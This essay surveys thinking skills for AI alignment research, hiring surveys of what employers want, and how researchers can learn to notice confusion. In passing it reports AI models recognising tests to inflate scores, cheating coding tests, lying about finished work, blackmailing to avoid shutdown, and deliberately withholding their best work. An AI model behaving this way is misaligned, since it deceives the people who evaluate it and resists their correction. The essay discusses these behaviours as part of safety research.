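# Thinking skills for AI alignment research, and whether they can be taught

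## What do alignment researchers do, and how could one tell that they do it well?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. It is the technical core of AI safety, which also includes company procedures, standards and law. Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, in universities and in small non-profits. Many of them worry most about systems that nobody has built yet. Partly for that reason, some think that progress requires more than technical knowledge. They think it also depends on habits of thought, such as noticing when an observation does not fit one's beliefs, or continuing to work on a problem when there is no obvious way to start. A few organisations have tried to teach these habits.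 To judge whether they succeeded, one needs to know what alignment researchers do and how to tell good work from bad.

### Two kinds of working day

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment work by how people can check it. In experimental research, which he calls "empirical", researchers train, test and inspect AI models, and they can check a doubtful result with another experiment. In conceptual research, they work mainly by argument, definition and mathematics. Others can check a proof line by line, but it is harder to check whether the theorem concerns the right thing, which they do mainly by thinking and arguing about it.

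*Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike of Anthropic, describes experiments in which his colleagues give one AI model, the auditor, a scenario to explore, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a separate model judges the transcript. Around the time of its work on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the team saw early signs that models could tell tests from real use, which might inflate their scores. The team traced much of this awareness to one dataset and removed that dataset. The resulting model recognised tests far less often and also misbehaved less. A day of such work consists of reading transcripts, forming a hypothesis about a cause, starting a training run and comparing two numbers.

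One example of conceptual work is a puzzle that Nate Soares discussed in 2022, when he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit and one of the first organisations to study alignment. The puzzle is how to build a very capable AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond has a crisp definition (carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice), so researchers can set aside disputes about human values and study only how to point a system at any goal at all. An obvious first answer is to reward the system for making diamonds in many training environments. Soares objects that this yields a system good at making diamond-like things in those environments, and that nothing holds it to the target once its abilities grow far beyond them. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans invented birth control. The researcher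 then tries to say what further property would hold the target in place, and looks for the next failure. A day of this work may produce one paragraph, or only a reason to delete one. Taylor et al. (2016) describe the same experience with formal goals. Naive attempts to write them down usually produce functions that reward behaviour nobody intended, which researchers discover by reading the function and thinking it through.

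Empirical and conceptual research overlap more than the examples suggest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task crisp when experts can verify success and agree on it, and fuzzy when they cannot. An automated audit is partly fuzzy even though it ends in a number, because someone has to choose which misbehaviour to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read an ambiguous transcript. One reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. Some conceptual questions have also become testable. Carlsmith notes that earlier writers could only argue about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so as to keep other aims, but more capable models have let researchers test some of these ideas. A habit that helps with untestable questions might therefore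 help both kinds of researcher, though conceptual researchers have less else to rely on.

### A field without agreed problems

Following the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, a field is called pre-paradigmatic when it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) applied the term to artificial intelligence as a whole. In a field with a paradigm, all researchers recognise certain puzzles as important. Automated planning had something like a paradigm, because its researchers shared a formal language called STRIPS and tried their programs on the same problems, such as delivering packages with the least time and fuel. Elsewhere in AI, people tended to pick a method they liked and then define their question to suit it. Alignment researchers risk doing the same, and a method that works well on today's models may not be relevant to the systems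 they fear.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts about 800 links into separate research agendas. Many of these agendas have their own account of why the work will help, and their own critics. Most of the industry funds one approach, adjusting models by optimising their outputs. The review's entry on it lists roughly a dozen assumptions, including that progress will be smooth and that deception is hard for a model. There is also disagreement about what counts as safety research. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), many researchers would probably accept that it is any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, but the field often treats some of this research as marginal.

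Still, the label fits some kinds of alignment work better than others. Anthropic's auditors share tools and a metric, and Carlsmith thinks that much experimental work already looks like normal science. People who ask what it would mean for a superhuman system to be "aimed" at a goal have no comparable tools or metric. MIRI calls their work deconfusion, meaning research that aims to make a muddled question clear enough to be worth working on. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* describes the goal as thinking about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and takes infinity as its example. A child who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in much the same way. Georg Cantor and others later built concepts of infinite size under which that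 subtraction has no definite meaning, and a student who learns them stops making the mistake.

A student can understand Cantor's ideas without being as clever as Cantor, because once someone has made an idea clear, others can learn it. A course in thinking skills would have to teach students to make ideas clear themselves, and it does not follow that this ability can be taught too.

Deconfusion is also hard for outsiders to recognise. Anna Salamon, then president of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, said in MIRI's update that without the concept, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". MIRI conceded that people had to recognise its progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

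### Does alignment give researchers feedback?

Engineers who make models more capable work in a short feedback loop. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe equivalent. Researchers want to know whether a model will act against people's intentions once it is in use, and with a sufficiently powerful model, finding out by trying would be too dangerous. So they measure proxies, such as honesty tests or results on weaker models, and then have to judge how much the proxies reveal. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) adds that a safety claim is a claim that bad behaviour will never occur, which no finite run of good behaviour can prove. A model may also pass an evaluation because it hides its faults.

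In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, explains why success so far may mislead. The misaligned models that researchers had seen by then were easy to catch, because they wrote out their bad reasoning or fell for invented scenarios, and a human could confirm the misalignment by reading the transcript. Overseers could not check a system smarter than themselves this way, so he thinks the field had faced only the easy version of the problem. Soares expects something more abrupt, a "sharp left turn" in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to new domains but its alignment does not. He imagines someone scanning mammal brains throughout evolution and decoding the visual cortex rather well. Then one primate invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scanner no longer helps.

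Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, thinks that feedback is much less scarce than this. His main example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating, such as by bypassing the tests that its code should pass. Researchers can provoke reward hacking in the lab, try a remedy and measure whether it helped. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, but in 2022 he estimated a better than 50% chance that researchers could study it the same way, if it proves to be a problem at all. He also points out that many methods depend on a condition that researchers can test early. For example, some methods require people to understand a model's internals, which researchers can attempt on a model too weak to do harm. Others require that a model be unable to distinguish staged attacks from real use, which researchers can also check.

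Much of the disagreement is about timing. A method can break when models change, for example when they start representing information in a new way. If the change appears well before models become dangerous, researchers have time to study it. Gabriel Alfour of the company Conjecture, arguing against Christiano, expected such changes to come too late.

Later experience supports Christiano at least on the claim that reward hacking can be measured, though measuring it has not eliminated it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from 2026 showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Leike reports a better outcome for "agentic misalignment", which covers acts such as blackmail by a model trying to avoid shutdown. Anthropic added some targeted training data, and from September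 2025 the measured rate fell to essentially zero. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also describes mixed progress, with alignment improving as models grow more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

None of this tests the case that Hubinger and Soares fear, and Leike himself says the field is still working "on easy mode" while people can read and understand what models produce. Hubinger's partial remedy is the model organism, a model that researchers give a known fault so that they can check whether a method finds it. This restores a feedback loop as long as the built-in fault resembles a natural one.

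The dispute matters for how people learn alignment research. Beginners can learn from frequent, low-stakes mistakes if they get good feedback, but with poor feedback they can practise a bad habit for years without realising it.

### Signs of a good researcher

Suppose a young researcher drops a promising metric after a week because she sees that a model could satisfy it by flattering its users. She may have read about the flaw in an earlier paper, which is knowledge. She may have practised looking for such flaws until it became routine, which is a trainable skill. She may have always distrusted neat numbers, which is disposition, a category that here includes raw talent. Or her mentor may have told her, which is part of her circumstances, along with money, computing power and good colleagues. These four explanations look alike from outside. A programme that claims to improve people's thinking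 is making a claim only about skill, so knowledge, disposition and circumstances are rival explanations for any success it reports.

MIRI wrote in its 2018 update that it used to require an extremely close fit in "research taste" (the ability to judge, before the work is done, which problems, experiments and explanations will prove worthwhile). It added that many of its people arrived with a taste for foundations and that they benefited from local research traditions. If those people did good work, hiring, disposition and colleagues could each explain it, and their effects would be hard to separate.

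Good work is also hard to measure. Counting papers is the most convenient method, but it misses unpublished work. MIRI stopped publishing its new research by default in 2018, so that work would have added almost nothing to a paper count, whatever its quality. Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures problems that are already clear enough for somebody to write a paper on. Publication also doesn't mean that anyone checked the result. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He coded that pilot alone, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs up to 27.8%, but even that share would make them uncommon.

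Citations measure attention, and in a field where people choose questions to suit their methods, a paper can be cited often because its method is easy to reuse. A job offer is stronger evidence of good work, since the employer commits a salary to it, but offers also depend on how many posts have funding that year. If an employer hires people who share its taste, an offer mainly shows that the candidate agrees with the employer.

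Peer judgement ought to be a better test, and for experimental work it probably is. For conceptual work, Carlsmith reports that people disagree about which existing research is any good. Some think conceptual work is basically the only kind of alignment research that matters, and others think it is basically irrelevant. Agreement would not settle much either, because a whole field can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

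The last measure is whether later work proves a researcher right. Michael Faraday worked on electromagnetism from intuitions that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few lines of mathematics. This is the most convincing of the five measures and the least usable. It can take decades, it rewards lucky guesses, and people forget the researchers whose intuitions came to nothing. In alignment, the evidence might also be the very disaster that the work was meant to prevent. Written forecasts let us assess a researcher's judgment a little sooner. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up a model's initial training would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment, and about two years later he lowered it to 1–5%. He was assessing his own forecast, but he had a written estimate to check.

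### What would show that a programme taught a skill

MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors for some months, illustrates why it is hard to show that teaching works. If a similar fellowship admitted 50 of 1,000 applicants and later found 40 of the 50 in research jobs, they might have found those jobs anyway because they were strong applicants. This would be a selection effect, a difference in results that comes from who got in or who stayed rather than from what they learned. Ruling it out requires a comparison group of similar people who did not attend. Applicants who narrowly missed a place could form this group, but it would be better to choose by lot who attends from among equally good applicants. Even then, the comparison would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, including the mentor and salary. To measure the effect of the thinking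 lessons, one would have to give both groups the same mentoring and only one of them the lessons.

The test must also differ from the exercises. Someone who spends a week on logic puzzles will get better at logic puzzles, but alignment research needs skills that transfer, meaning that people can use what they learned on one kind of task on a different kind. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test for AI agents that could also work for people. Participants receive the records of a finished research project whose outcome they do not know, and are judged on how well they continue the work. The judges should not know who took the course.

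Finally, an evaluation has to follow up with participants after a year to see whether they still use what they practised. People leave an intense workshop full of resolve, and a questionnaire on the last afternoon measures that along with any skill they gained. The follow-up would also have to reach those who left the field, because those who stayed are more likely to reply and to think well of the course.

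## Which skills do researchers and employers say the work needs?

Several people and organisations have listed the skills they think alignment research needs, some by reflecting on their own work and others by asking employers. The lists record what experienced people believe, and hardly anyone has checked them against how well researchers later did.

### A list from around 2015

*How to make someone who has a shot at creating technical foundations for beneficial superintelligence*, a working document of about fifteen pages, gives the most detailed list. It is unsigned and undated, but appears to date from 2015. Its notes mention, mostly by first name, people who are almost certainly Anna Salamon of CFAR, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, and Kenzi Amodei and Val Smith, who both worked at CFAR that year. CFAR (2015) announced a three-week summer programme for MIRI that July,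 meant to make participants better at technical research on aligning superintelligence. In its review of the year, CFAR linked to a "highly incoherent" working document of skills it had tried to get across. This is probably the same document, but CFAR did not give its title.

Most entries include a "story", a sentence that begins "As an AI alignment researcher, I need" and then gives the reason. The first of the seven headings is "No-holds-barred Gears Thinking". Gears are the parts of a mental model that show how one thing causes another. Researchers should build their understanding from gears without waiting for social permission. When experts hold an opinion, for example, a researcher should ask how they reached it, not whether she has the credentials to disagree.

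The second heading, "Drive to Actually Win", is about wanting a solution so much that one's mind returns to the problem in the shower. The writers warn against forcing this, because people who try to adopt a goal they don't feel tend to work poorly or burn out. The document therefore lists caring deeply without self-sacrifice as a skill to learn.

"Whole-problem Engagement" is the longest part, and it includes research taste and noticing confusion. It means facing the entire problem without turning away from it. In one exercise, a researcher draws on a whiteboard everything she thinks is inside an AI and what each part does, knowing that the drawing will be wrong. She can then ask how her current project connects to the drawing, and she should worry if her answer depends on a step she can't explain.

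"PressurePointing" means finding the place where an idea fails, such as by asking how it would work in an AI built to make diamonds. The researcher must then attack her own criticism, because someone who can find fault with everything cannot tell a sound idea from an unsound one. "Actual rigor" includes checking whether a proposed solution has merely moved the problem. For example, a design for a chess program might include a box labelled "good move detector", but building that detector is nearly all of the difficulty.

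The sixth heading is "Recursively creating new thinking skills". After a mistake, the researcher asks which general habit would have prevented it and tries to acquire that habit. The last heading, "Effective collaboration", has only one developed entry, followed by "lots of other things". That entry is about knowing what role colleagues think the researcher has, to avoid causing friction by accident.

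Much of this is closer to disposition than to skill. The writers thought that people could train courage and drive, which most people would call matters of temperament. They gave technical knowledge much less space. They included a part on creating new applied mathematics and an entry on designing cheap experiments, but "Basic knowledge of the AI risk problem" gets a single line and programming has no entry at all. They had in mind someone who would do conceptual research, probably at a place like MIRI.

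MIRI had asked for a similar combination in an earlier post about experts in "Friendly AI", its old name for safe and beneficial AI. They would need to produce new mathematics and have good habits of reasoning. MIRI noted that the swimmer Michael Phelps spent three to six hours a day in the pool, and asked who practises reasoning for that long. Salamon took the case to funders. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, records a recommended grant of $111,757 to train 45 promising AI students in "the thinking skills most relevant to AI alignment". According to the project summary, leaders in the field had found that practice in overcoming cognitive biases was crucial to progress. The summary doesn't name these leaders or give an example of such progress.

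### The case for philosophy of science

Roman Leventov, an engineer with ten years' experience building databases and distributed systems, called for more academic training in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, written before the summer of 2023 to the fellowship now called MATS. He argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at philosophy of science and research methodology, because the field is pre-paradigmatic and they cannot simply copy accepted methods. He also thought that alignment requires combining scientific and philosophical claims, since it involves ethics, and that researchers often handled the concept of risk badly. Staff at AI companies can partly make up for weaknesses in these skills by running many experiments, but independent researchers usually cannot afford to.

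Leventov complained that too much alignment writing bases its reasoning on intuitions when it could start from established scientific theories. He thought this was an important reason why the work fails to accumulate. University students learn good method from their supervisors over several years. A fellowship of a few months is too short for that, so he proposed teaching it directly in seminars. He found only two seminars from the previous cohort that came close to doing this, a debate on how much to invest in interpretability (research into what happens inside a model) and a session on technical writing.

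Leventov also wanted future theorists to spend less time on machine learning courses and more on cognitive science. One reader replied that software engineering lets people run experiments very quickly, "which makes it harder to be wrong". Leventov answered that learning from one's own mistakes is inefficient, and that theorists would gain more from reading about how other people's systems had failed. The reader's point is stronger for errors that nobody has written up yet, and a new field will have many of those.

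His advice also rested on his view that newcomers paid too much attention to large language models, and that it was plausible nobody would be using the current kind within five years. The five years are not up, but so far employers still value expertise in these models. According to interviews at the end of 2025, expertise in evaluating them was one of the few things that could get an outsider considered for safety research at a leading AI company.

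A MATS organiser replied that the programme already taught a "T-model" of breadth, depth and originality in research. Breadth means reading widely and noticing gaps, and depth means forming testable hypotheses and carrying out the research. Originality includes working backwards from a threat and using the builder-breaker method, in which a researcher alternates between proposing a solution and describing a case where it fails. MATS had also run research strategy workshops the previous winter. Leventov accepted that this covered most of what he wanted. He also conceded that people who join a team with a clear agenda need much less philosophy of science, since someone else has already chosen the questions. This narrows his claim to independent researchers, founders and research leaders.

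### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews to find out what kinds of people the field lacked. They spoke with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts, for between 30 minutes and two hours each time. From these interviews they described three types of people.

Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments and open new lines of research. Most can run experiments themselves, but they choose them based on their own theory. MATS's examples include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Iterators are strong experimentalists who build fast feedback loops and run many experiments. MATS thought that they could develop research taste through this work. Its central example was Ethan Perez. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but they contribute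 most by managing people and projects and by communicating. MATS put most of its own staff in this group.

Employers mostly wanted iterators. Safety teams at the big AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to run them. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put iterators first. They had little use for another connector, because most existed to pursue their founding connector's ideas. Organisations needed amplifiers as they approached twenty staff, and those with ten to thirty ranked amplifiers above iterators. Funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals within a few established directions. Academics also wanted iterators most, though they valued connectors more than the companies did. A typical request was for 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors.

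One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, said there were already many such people "who don't actually have very good ideas". Some employers wanted an amplifier with research vision but had noticed that people with vision tended to be worse at compromise. They chose people who could compromise, since the existing leaders could supply the vision.

These answers show what organisations would pay for, which depends on what they already have. One reader of the results compared asking organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants, since the number can be low even when the job is important. Headcounts can also undervalue amplifiers. When someone from Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were its most important hire, MATS replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more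 iterators, so an organisation may badly need managers and still ask for only a few.

The types also help to explain why the other lists differ so much. Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, separates people who lead research from those who contribute to it, and theoretical from empirical work. The leader of a theoretical project needs "extremely strong epistemics and research taste", partly because there is so little feedback from reality. A contributor to an empirical project needs to be a strong programmer but needs only moderate research taste. The working document from around 2015 describes leading theoretical research, while most employers in 2024 were hiring contributors to empirical work. In 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of only one organisation, Christiano's Alignment Research Center, that offered jobs to contributors to theoretical work.

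### What employers said at the end of 2025

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 and published the results in 2026. John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews, speaking with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. He described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He also covered governance, but with fewer interviews.

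Technical teams still most wanted to hire iterators, though demand for amplifiers was growing. In 2024 employers' predictions about future needs had differed, but now most of the technical organisations interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experimental work. Teichman said that the 2024 types remained useful, but that companies were starting to look for a mixture of connector and iterator, or at least for iterators with "extreme research taste". MATS called research taste perhaps the most essential skill to cultivate and the hardest to pin down.

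Employers also put more weight on independence. They had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they looked for people who could set their own direction and work without much help. To judge this, they trusted publications less than a recommendation from a colleague they knew who had worked with the candidate. Some complained that a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could do well without close supervision. Technical candidates often lacked experience navigating a large shared codebase. Many technically strong candidates for governance work did not know how government institutions work.

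The two rounds give only limited evidence of change. MATS did not formally check its 2024 findings, and the later round was smaller and covered a wider field, so some of the difference may come from who was asked. The growing demand for connectors is also still a forecast, so a newcomer who trained as one in 2026 would be relying on jobs that employers mostly had not yet created.

In 2026, however, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run talent programmes in AI safety, concluded that the hardest posts to fill were for generalists, such as programme managers, founders and chiefs of staff, rather than researchers. They based this on about 30 conversations with senior leaders. They reported that a research post might attract dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post often drew hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who met the core requirements. They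 counted more than 20 research fellowships, expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and about seven programmes for other roles, with around 300 places. Their conclusion fits the demand for amplifiers that MATS found, but it is little help in identifying which skills make research good. The two organisations also explicitly declined to rank generalists above researchers in importance.

### Where the lists agree and conflict

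| Question | Working document | Leventov | MATS interviews, 2024 | MATS interviews, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is research taste important? | Yes, to find fruitful lines of inquiry | Wants better judgement about strategy | Yes, and iterators can gain it through experience | Yes, perhaps the most essential skill |
| Trust oneself or defer? | Trust one's own models, and treat experts as evidence | Start from established science | Usually work within an existing agenda | Work independently, with a trusted colleague's recommendation |
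| Originality or execution? | Mostly originality | A small number of well-founded approaches | Mostly execution | Execution now, more originality within two years |
| Is programming important? | No entry | Less so for theorists | Yes, with a very high bar at AI companies | Yes, including work in large codebases |
| Are social skills important? | One developed entry | Not discussed | Yes, above all in growing organisations | Yes, above all in governance |

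The sources agree only partly on research taste, because they use the term differently. In the working document, taste includes a sensitivity to simplicity, beauty and elegance. The employers of 2025 meant something more practical, such as choosing a promising direction and keeping a project to a sensible size without constant guidance. A mathematician might have the first kind of taste but still struggle to finish projects on time.

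The conflict over deference is more serious. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt goes further than the working document. He has worked on the problem for about a decade and advises newcomers to study what earlier researchers learned but to "defer as little as possible", especially on the background assumptions that decide what they investigate. People can spend years in a research programme without questioning such an assumption, and by then it is hard to leave. A team that hires people to carry out its existing agenda will not easily find out if the agenda is mistaken.

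The case for deferring to experts is that most beginners' original ideas are bad, as employers had noticed in 2024. Leventov's complaint about reasoning piled on intuitions suggests that more confidence could make this worse. tsvibt also warns that people who ask what alignment even means are often questioning the easiest assumption, which lets them avoid what an experienced researcher is trying to tell them. He wants them to doubt their own proposals until they understand why those proposals cannot work. The working document asks researchers to describe an opponent's view so well that the opponent accepts the description. Neither text recommends ignoring experts, but both disagree with employers about who should choose the research question. The answer may reasonably differ between someone in a first job and someone starting a new line of research.

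It is harder to say how much a researcher should trust herself. According to the working document, she should trust her models exactly as much as they deserve. This is correct, but she gets so little feedback that she may not find out for years how much trust they deserved.

### How much the lists can prove

People who do well may be wrong about why. One note in the working document reads, "Anna thinks *most* of her power comes from strategic use of steeling", which means looking for the strongest version of an idea. Salamon could observe that she did this often, but not how well she would have done without it. People who used the same technique and did poorly had no reason to write it down. tsvibt acknowledges such limits, saying that he mentored a number of people "with unknown success" and that he offers his advice without evidence.

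Unlike researchers describing themselves, employers have the advantage of having watched several people attempt the same job. But they describe only the jobs they have. They notice a skill when it is scarce, so they may never mention an essential skill that every applicant already has. They also know little about the people they turned down, who might have done the job well. Because MATS merged anonymous interviews into a shared view, readers cannot tell whether a finding came from fifteen employers or from three who spoke forcefully.

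Several of the groups that made these lists also offered training in what they recommended. CFAR taught the reasoning skills it emphasised, and Kairos and Constellation announced a residency for generalists in the same post that described the shortage of them. This doesn't prove bias, since they may well have chosen what to teach because they already believed it mattered. But a recommendation and a training programme from the same organisation should count as one piece of evidence.

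One proposal in the later MATS report could produce better evidence. Some employers wanted every fellow to leave with a standard assessment by their mentor of their research taste, speed, communication and independence, for use in hiring. If MATS also kept the assessments, and some years later asked judges who had not seen them to rate the fellows' research, it could find out which of these qualities had predicted good work.

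## How does noticing confusion work, and can it become a habit?

Noticing confusion means registering that an observation does not fit what one believes, before explaining it away. The best-known account is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), which describes his own failure to do this. Someone in a chatroom asked for advice for a friend with sudden chest pains. The friend had called an ambulance, but the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left, and the pains were getting worse. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who had read that ambulance crews in New York took even habitual callers to hospital for fear of lawsuits. But he also remembered that doctors had often stayed calm about symptoms that alarmed him and had always been right, so he told the chatroom that if the paramedics had left, it must be nothing. The man who had asked later said that his friend had made the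 whole thing up.

Yudkowsky had felt that his explanation was "a little forced" but ignored the feeling. He concluded that a good reasoner should be "more confused by fiction than by reality", because someone who can explain every outcome equally well has no idea which one will happen.

One reader thought Yudkowsky had done nothing irrational, because the stranger had no obvious reason to lie, people often call ambulances in a panic, and a vague memory of reading about ambulance rules is weak evidence. Another reader pointed out that people remember the ignored hunches that turned out to be right and forget the ones that were wrong, which is a problem for every anecdote about noticing confusion. Still, Yudkowsky definitely made a mistake when he changed his beliefs about ambulances to fit the story without asking whether the story was true.

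### From a vague feeling to a test

Yudkowsky got through only the first two of the skill's several steps. He had a specific expectation and noticed the mismatch, but he accepted the first explanation that came to mind. An invented research example shows the remaining steps.

Suppose a researcher wants to detect when a language model is lying. She trains a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to sort its answers into honest and dishonest. The probe is right on 96% of new questions, so the experiment seems to have worked.

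Before celebrating, she writes down what else should be true if the probe really detects lying. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and it presumably needs many of them to work out the true answer and then say something else. A probe that reads only the first layer should therefore do little better than chance, but when she trains one, it scores 94%.

Her first thought is that the model decides to lie very early. This might be right, but she writes it down as one hypothesis among others and doesn't act on it yet. Then she tries to say exactly what doesn't fit. The first layer contains little more than the words of the prompt, so a probe that succeeds there is probably detecting those words.

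Now she can test both the observation and her beliefs. She first checks for a bug, such as test questions that also appear in the training data, and finds none. Then she rereads the prompts. Every dishonest example opens with an instruction to play a character, and no honest example does. When she includes the instruction in both kinds of example, the first-layer probe falls to 51% and the original probe to 63%. The 96% was correct, but it measured how well the probe detected whether the prompt asked for role-play.

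She would have missed this if she had not committed to an expectation about the first layer. The headline number was what she had hoped to see, so it gave her no reason for doubt.

### How far should a surprise move a belief?

We can answer this with Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Suppose she was 95% sure that her probe detected lying. She thought there was a 2% chance of a high score at the first layer if it did, and a 50% chance if it detected something else.

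Imagine 1,000 projects like hers. In 950 of them the probe detects lying, and 2% of those, or 19, show a high first-layer score. In the other 50 it detects something else, and half of those, or 25, show the high score. She knows that she is in one of these 44 projects, and the probe detects lying in only 19 of them:

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50) = 0.019 / 0.044 ≈ 43%

Her confidence should fall from 95% to about 43%. One surprise is enough to make a near-certainty slightly worse than an even bet.

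Explaining the result away means changing the 2%. If she sees the high score, thinks of the story about early lying and decides that such a score was 40% likely all along, the same formula leaves her belief almost unchanged, at about 94%, even though she has learned only that she can invent a reason. Writing the expectation down beforehand helps prevent this.

The calculation also assumes that the observation is sound. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a bug that produces a high first-layer score whatever the probe detects. Then a bug is the most likely explanation of what she saw, at about 72%, and her confidence in the probe should fall only to about 80%. If she looks for the bug and rules it out, her confidence should drop to the earlier 43%. Nobody knows such probabilities exactly, but the calculation gives her a reason to check the measurement before she revises her theory. Yudkowsky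 could have made a similar check by asking the man how well he knew his friend.

### Making the response automatic

A researcher can understand all this and still fail to do it when busy. One common remedy is a trigger-action plan, which CFAR taught in its workshops. The researcher decides in advance what she will do when a certain thing happens. For example, when she hears herself say "that's odd", she will write down what she had expected. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of them in 2006 and found a medium-to-large effect on whether people achieved their goals. But many of those plans had an obvious trigger, such as a time or a place, and confusion is much easier to miss. Yudkowsky described it as a quiet strain at the back of the mind.

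Raymond Arnold, who designs workshops on solving confusing problems, tries to get around this in *Scaffolding for "Noticing Metacognition"*. He treats confusion as having no model that accounts for the situation, and he finds it murky and uncomfortable, so people avoid it. Surprise is easier to detect because the eyes widen or the person says "oh", so he uses it as the cue to ask whether one is also confused. If so, the next step is to write down as precisely as possible what is confusing, or to explain it to a friend.

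Beginners practise on puzzle video games. At first they only make a tally mark whenever they notice one of seven states, including surprise, confusion, boredom and being stuck, then return to the puzzle. They start responding to the states once noticing them takes less effort. Games produce these states reliably, but they are imperfect training for real life. A designer put the odd details there on purpose, so almost every one is worth writing down, whereas Arnold warns that real life contains too many such moments to track them all.

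He believes years of this made him better at debugging code and thinking about strategy. He also says the benefit is hard to prove and that it is easy to fool oneself about it.

Logan Strohl's method, called naturalism, is slower. The student patiently and directly observes her own experience, much as a field naturalist watches birds. She chooses a question she cares about and guesses which small experience is central to it. She then spends days or weeks learning to spot that experience and collecting instances of it. She tries responding differently only after that. Someone studying her own confusion might record what happens just before she thinks "it's probably fine". According to Arnold, Strohl thinks people can eventually notice the moments that lead up to a mental state.

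Unlike naturalism, a trigger-action plan fixes the response at the start. When a reader raised this difference, Arnold agreed that reacting at once changes the mind one is trying to observe and so distorts what one sees. But he thought observing without responding takes a long time to help, and he wanted exercises whose value people could see quickly. Strohl's naturalism seems better suited to people who do not yet know what their own confusion feels like, because they could not write a usable trigger.

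There is little direct evidence that any of these methods works for confusion. In 2014 one researcher counted confusions on a phone for five weeks, using a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy in which patients count a thought or action each time they notice it. The researcher counted only conflicts between two beliefs, not failures to understand something. The total was 150, or about four a day, and the weekly average rose by the third week and stayed up. The researcher first calculated that the chance of such a rise was about 0.4% if nothing had really changed, but a reader found an error and put the figure at about 8%, which the researcher accepted. The rise might also have come from remembering to record confusions more often. Still, the experiment produced some concrete successes. For example, the researcher had ignored a slight pattern in a website's statistics, which suggested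 that a recent change was causing trouble for some visitors, until the counting habit brought it back to mind.

### Having something to be confused about

A person who expects nothing in particular can't notice a mismatch, however well she has trained. People can easily lack specific expectations in conceptual alignment research, where they repeat familiar arguments about systems that do not exist yet. In *Fake thinking and real thinking* (2025), Carlsmith describes the difference between this kind of rote thinking and trying to find out what is true.

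Carlsmith breaks the difference between fake and real thinking into five contrasts. "Map" thinking focuses on concepts, while "world" thinking focuses on the things they stand for. "Hollow" thinking uses concepts that the thinker does not quite believe in, and "solid" thinking uses ones she does. "Rote" thinking repeats an old conclusion, while "new" thinking works it out afresh. A "soldier" defends a position, and a "scout" tries to see what is there. "Dry" thinking leaves the thinker unmoved, while in "visceral" thinking she feels that the answer matters. Carlsmith finds that the five usually go together in his own mind. He does not mean that fake thinking is dishonest, and he worries that the word "fake" is too harsh.

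His remedies mostly involve making a question concrete. When he wondered whether AI systems could automate alignment research, he pictured people he knows at Anthropic trying to use a future version of the company's Claude model for it. In one scene they can't tell whether the research it produces is any good, in another the model deliberately holds back its best work, and in a third everything goes well. He then imagined having confidently predicted the opposite. A researcher can compare scenes like these with later events. "Experts will disagree about whether the model's proposals are any good" is a more useful prediction than "alignment research will be hard to automate", which is compatible with nearly anything, because it could turn out to be false.

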